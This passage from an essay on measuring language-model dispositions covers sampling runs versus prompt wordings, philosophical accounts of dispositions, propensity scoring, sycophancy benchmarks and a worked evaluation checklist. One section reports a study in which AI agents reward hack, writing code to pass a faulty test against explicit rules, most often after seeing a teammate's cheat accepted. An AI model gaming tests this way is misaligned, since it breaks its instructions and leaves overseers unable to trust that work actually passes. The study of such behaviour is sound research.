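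New wordings also cost time to write and check, which makes repeated runs more attractive. If preparing one wording costs as much as c runs, the most efficient number of runs per wording is about

n_r = sqrt(c × V_run / V_prompt)

In the car-ban example, if a new wording costs as much as ten runs, the evaluator should run each wording six or seven times. If another model writes the wordings at almost no cost, one or two runs of each are enough.

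## What evidence would show a stable disposition?

By testing enough wordings, the evaluator can estimate how often her model answers "yes" to questions about car bans. If she calls this a disposition, she is also making a claim about situations her test doesn't cover.

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that objects can differ in their dispositions because of "merely possible behaviours." Philosophers therefore link dispositions with statements about what would happen. For example, the 2016 version of the encyclopedia's entry links calling something soluble with saying that it would dissolve if someone put it into water.

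This conditional doesn't always identify dispositions correctly. A poison is disposed to kill whoever swallows it, but an antidote can prevent the death. Philosophers call this *masking*. The opposite problem is *mimicking*. A steel pot wired to a bomb would fly apart if someone struck it, but steel isn't fragile. *Finkish* dispositions disappear when the test begins, as when a safety device cuts the current the moment someone touches a live wire.

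In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser explains that the philosopher David Lewis's amended version of the conditional handles finks but not masks. Schlosser suggests a further change to handle both. According to *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021), no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

A system prompt that tells a model to stay neutral on politics could hide a tendency to favor car bans, and so could a top-p setting that removes the answer "yes." A list that always puts "yes" first could make a model appear to have that tendency when it doesn't. Even without settling the debate, an evaluator therefore has to say which conditions her claim assumes and test whether the behavior depends on something else in the prompt.

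*Minkish dispositions* also argues that a thing can have a disposition without always displaying it when the right stimulus comes. Similarly, a language model that refuses a request in 99% of runs is still disposed to refuse it. A claim about a model should therefore give a rate, such as "in situations of this kind, the model does this about 90% of the time."

A single rate, like the 83% scores in the previous section, can hide whether the behavior varies between runs of the same situation or between situations, so a researcher should run each situation at least twice.

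### Three claims and the variation each needs

The evaluator could draw three conclusions of increasing strength from her tests.

| Claim | What she has to vary |
|---|---|
| This model answers "yes" to this prompt. | The random draws, at the settings users get |
| This model favors car bans when people ask about city planning. | The wording, the city, the role and the task |
| Training a model in this way produces one that favors car bans. | The training seed, across several trained copies |

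In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) likewise argues that stronger claims need more evidence. Accuracy and reliability may be enough when a model only sorts text into categories, but a researcher who reports that the model has a personality trait also has to show that the score measures that trait.

The number of copies matters far more than the number of runs for the claim about training. Eighty runs from each of three copies give 240 answers but only three observations of what the training produces. If all three copies favor car bans, the 95% upper bound on the share of copies that would not favor them is 63%. If ten copies all favor them, the bound is still 26%.

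Very few organizations could train a leading model ten times. A developer could more cheaply repeat only the later stages of training from one base model, but this would test only those stages. Successive releases can't substitute for repeated runs, because the developer usually changes the data and methods as well as the seed. If a tendency disappears, an outsider can't tell which change was responsible.

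New versions are a problem for the weaker claims too. Lin warns that evidence of reliability applies only to the version tested, because a model may respond differently to identical prompts after an update.

### Measuring a propensity

Most tests report a propensity as a simple rate, such as the share of flattering replies. This rate depends on which situations the evaluator included. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to separate the model's tendency from the demands of each question.

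They start from a standard model of ability tests, in which a more able person is always more likely to succeed. A propensity is different because a language model can have too much of it as well as too little. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A very cautious language model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500, so both would miss the best option.

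Each question therefore has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and a model with propensity θ should do well if θ lies between them:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ - b_l)) × σ(a(b_u - θ))

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(-x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a controls how sharply performance falls at the limits. The factor A sets the highest probability to 1. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also replace a with a + exp(1/r) - 1, where r is half the interval's width. This makes the slope steeper for narrow intervals and so keeps the probability close to 50% at each limit.

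In the money example, θ is risk aversion and the limits are -3 and 1. With a = 1, the formula gives these probabilities of choosing the best option:

| Risk aversion θ | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% | 4% |

To measure a model's propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave it about 250 easy questions for each one. GPT-4.1 had used a written guide to assign limits to each question. The researchers then found the value of θ that best fit the model's right and wrong answers.

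One study tested twelve models on risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. Each model answered both without a system prompt and with seven different ones that pushed it toward levels of the trait from -3 to +3. Without a prompt, Llama 3.2 scored -2.79 on risk aversion, which is close to reckless, while Llama 3.3 scored 0.78.

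Prompting easily changed these defaults. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the level requested in the prompt and the measured level had a correlation of at least 0.9. Introversion was the exception, as only four of the twelve models reached that correlation. A default score therefore describes a model without instructions about that propensity, and the model users get could score quite differently under a company's system prompt.

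A useful measure should also predict behavior on other tests. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used a program to predict models' success from the abilities each question required. Adding propensities slightly improved its predictions for unfamiliar benchmarks, by 0.019 AUROC, but brought no clear gain on benchmarks like those it was trained on. The added data were ratings of the questions, not the models' own θ scores, so this is only indirect evidence that a score from one test predicts behavior on another.

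The method also assumes that a model has one value of θ for all the questions. An evaluator can check this by estimating θ separately in different contexts. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* provides 8,376 questions that could be used for this, covering 28 propensities, each spread over ten contexts such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each propensity has only about 30 questions per context, so small differences between contexts would be hard to distinguish from noise.

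### The persona and the model

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, asked how much of a model's behavior persists when its role changes. They had some models respond to everyday questions and others judge which of two responses better fit a written set of values. The judges weren't given the names of the models that wrote the responses, and the responding models weren't given the criteria. A judge's decisions counted for more if its own responses scored well.

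Chang and colleagues combined five models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, with five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the 25 scores, and the model explained 21%. They conclude that models have meaningful dispositions that persist across prompts.

The 21% suggests that something about each model carries over from one persona to another, but the size of that share depends on how different the personas are. If the personas' effects had been half as large and the models' effects the same, the persona's share would have been about 48%. The two reported shares also add up to 100%, so they don't show separately how much comes from sampling noise or from a persona that affects one model more than another.

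### A style that lasts across temperatures

Writing style provides some of the better evidence for a stable tendency. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of many human texts, from fiction to academic writing, and had them continue in the same style. They did this in English and Czech, mostly at temperatures of 0 and 1.

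The researchers scored each continuation on six dimensions of style in English and eight in Czech. One English dimension measures how much a text resembles a narrative, using features such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns. They then averaged the difference between each model's continuations and the human originals, and grouped the models with similar averages.

The same model at two temperatures usually ended up in the same group. This is much better evidence of a stable disposition than 80 answers to one question, because the models were continuing many kinds of text. It supports a claim about a range of situations, namely continuing a given text in its own style.

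There were exceptions. At T = 1, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo had similar styles, but their T = 0 versions fell into different main groups. GPT-3.5 in completion mode imitated English texts very well at T = 1 and very badly at T = 0. In Czech, some models repeated a sentence or paragraph endlessly at T = 0. Milička and colleagues had to leave them out, so the comparison excludes some of the largest effects of temperature.

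The system prompt could also affect style more than the model did. When GPT-3.5 received ChatGPT's long system prompt, its English style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under a short instruction. The style was stable across temperatures and many source texts, but not across system prompts.

### What Beacon's temperature test supports

*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026), a test of sycophancy, shows how a claim can go further than its evidence. Models were given a user's message and two prewritten replies, one that flatters or goes along with the user and one that reasons independently, and had to pick the better reply. Under the heading "policy stability," the researchers repeated the test on three models at higher temperatures. They separately tried new instructions meant to correct each model's weaknesses.

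| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 96.0% | 94.7% | 81.3% | 93.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92.0% | 18.7% | 61.3% |

The numbers are the share of choices that matched human judgments. There were only 75 items, so the differences up to T = 1 amount to one or two items. Pandey and colleagues attribute the decline at T = 2 to incoherent replies that contained no valid choice. They write that GPT-4o fell well below 50%, but their table gives 81.3%. Mixtral's unchanged score could mean that the model strongly favored its choices, but they also mention possible decoding constraints, which would make Mixtral's column weak evidence of stability.

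Gemma's score hardly changed between T = 0.1 and T = 1, but the new instructions lowered it by 32 points. The instructions were to choose the reply with the strongest conviction, while the human annotators had chosen the one with the better reasoning. Gemma may therefore have lost points by following the instructions rather than by becoming more sycophantic.

The standard prompt has a similar problem. It warned the models against being overly polite and told them to prefer direct replies, so a high score shows that a model can recognize flattery when told to look for it, but the model might still flatter users in its own replies. To test for that, an evaluator would have the model reply to users itself, vary whether the users state an opinion, and compare the replies.

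### When the situation changes the behavior

Sometimes a behavior that looks like a fixed trait changes almost completely in a new situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agents could submit honest code that failed that test or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, which Vaid counted as cheating.

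Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that could read a shared record of their teammates' work, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

More runs of the solo test would not have revealed that the 7% rate could rise above 90%. A thousand runs would only have measured the 7% to within about 1.6 percentage points.

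Vaid offers two explanations. The label "accepted" may act as permission, or the record may show agents a method they would not have found themselves. The evidence suggests that both matter. With nothing in the record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when a single sentence stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

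The change was partly limited to the conversation in which it happened. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In separate tests with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

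These results are consistent with the agents having dispositions. We could describe most of them as disposed to follow the rule when alone and to break it once they see that breaking it works. Testing the agents alone would have revealed only the first part of this conditional disposition.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By the usual bound, its rate of cheating in that situation is below about 3.5%. This is better evidence of a disposition to follow the rule than any number of solo runs, because other models usually broke the rule in the same situation, but it covers only one kind of task. Vaid also cites another 2026 study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the result may not extend to other Claude models or other settings.

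### Tests that repeat runs and change scenarios

Some recent studies vary both the random draws and the situation. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) started with 155 statements adapted from psychological questionnaires, such as the advice to put yourself in the shoes of someone you are upset with. They turned these into 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice and must choose between two actions, one that fits the statement and another that goes against it. They sampled 20 free-form replies per scenario from each of 25 models at a temperature of 1.

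Even in scenarios where people were evenly divided, a model usually recommended the same action in over 90% of its replies. A model could be this consistent within each scenario and still have no overall tendency. For example, a model that always recommends empathy in eight scenarios and never does in eight others is 100% consistent within each scenario, but it recommends empathy only half the time across all 16. An evaluator would need to compare results across scenarios to claim that a model generally favors empathy, because the 20 samples from each scenario only support a claim about that scenario.

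Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that models' questionnaire answers poorly predicted their advice. For example, many models endorsed thinking before acting, yet often recommended impulsive actions. However, the scenario instructions required the models to commit to one action, so the replies only show what a model recommends when a user insists on a clear answer. Its advice may differ when it is free to present both sides.

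A disposition should also lead a model to change its answer when something relevant changes. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) tested this with a survey that economists use to measure how much people value cleaner water. Six models advised a household on whether to vote for a policy that would improve water quality but raise the household's taxes. The annual tax ranged from $20 to $3,000, and each model answered every version ten times.

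At a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a "yes" vote in all 600 runs of the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. Its answers could not have been more consistent across runs, but when Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax instead, Haiku's typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, for a household with a higher income. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 recommended "yes" less often as the tax rose, and never at $3,000.

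Haiku's 600 matching answers therefore don't show that it values clean water at more than $3,000 a year. Haiku may tend to approve policies described as improvements, or to say "yes" in this format. Alexander and Kling did not reverse the order of the options, and they note that a bias toward "yes" could explain the flat results. Lin compares such a score to the reading of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which stays at the maximum and is little help in working out the water's temperature.

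Sonnet 5's sensitivity to price is better evidence that it was weighing costs and benefits, but it isn't proof. As Alexander and Kling point out, a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income. Sonnet 5's estimates were also about four times as high as people's. To tell whether a model is applying a rule of thumb or weighing costs and benefits, an evaluator would need further scenarios in which the two methods give different answers.

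### When one prompt is enough

An evaluator could reply that much of this is unnecessary for her purpose. If a city website shows one model-written answer to the same question every morning, at T = 0.2, repeated runs of that prompt at that temperature are the right evidence, because neither the wording nor the order of the options will change in use.

A test at low temperature can quickly disprove the claim that a model has a strong preference on a given prompt. If the model switches between "yes" and "no" at T = 0.2, the claim is false, and there is no need to repeat the test with 40 different cities in the prompt.

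But few uses of a model are as fixed as this. A company may keep the same system prompt for a year while users send millions of different messages. A program that sorts customer complaints has fixed instructions, but every complaint is new, so the evaluator has to vary the complaints. Dates, search results and earlier messages also become part of the prompt. The provider may update the model as well, and some models have no dated name that would let a customer notice the change. Alexander and Kling warn that such updates could affect their results for the two newest models they tested.

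### The checks in order

The evaluator of the car ban wants to make a claim about a range of situations. The checks that take the least work should come first, especially those that could make later ones unnecessary. All the results below are invented.

1. She writes down the claim before running anything: "When a user asks whether a large city should ban private cars from its center, this model says yes at least 80% of the time." She also lists the kinds of cities and wordings it covers.

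2. She checks that the temperature setting works, using a prompt with several likely answers. The answers spread out as they should at T = 2, so her original sweep did test four temperatures.

3. She reads the token probabilities for the original question. "Yes" has 99.8% at T = 1, which explains the 80 matching answers and supports the claim about this prompt.

4. She reverses the order of the options and also asks whether the city should keep its center open to cars, which serves as a reverse-keyed item. The model still favors the ban in over 90% of runs of each version. A habit of saying "yes" or picking the first option can't explain this.

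5. She writes 40 new prompts with different cities and wordings and runs each twice. Both runs agree every time, with 34 prompts in favor of a ban and 6 against. The rate is 85%, but with 40 prompts the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 93%. She can't yet claim at least 80%.

6. She looks at the exceptions. All six cities have little public transport. To test whether this is the reason, she takes ten cities where the model supported a ban and removes the trains and buses from their descriptions. It now opposes the ban in eight of them. She narrows her claim to cities with good public transport, and she will need new prompts to estimate the rate there, because these results suggested the change.

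7. She looks for triggers and masks. When she adds that the city's planners have already rejected a ban, support falls from 34 of the 40 prompts to 15. She reports this as part of the result and limits the claim to users who don't mention anyone else's opinion.

8. She gives the model a different task, drawing up 20 plans for city centers without mentioning bans. Only four of the plans ban private cars. Her claim is therefore about the advice the model gives when someone asks about a ban, and it does not predict what the model will propose unprompted.

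She has tested one trained copy, so she makes no claim about the training recipe. If the company releases a new version, she will have to start again from the second check.
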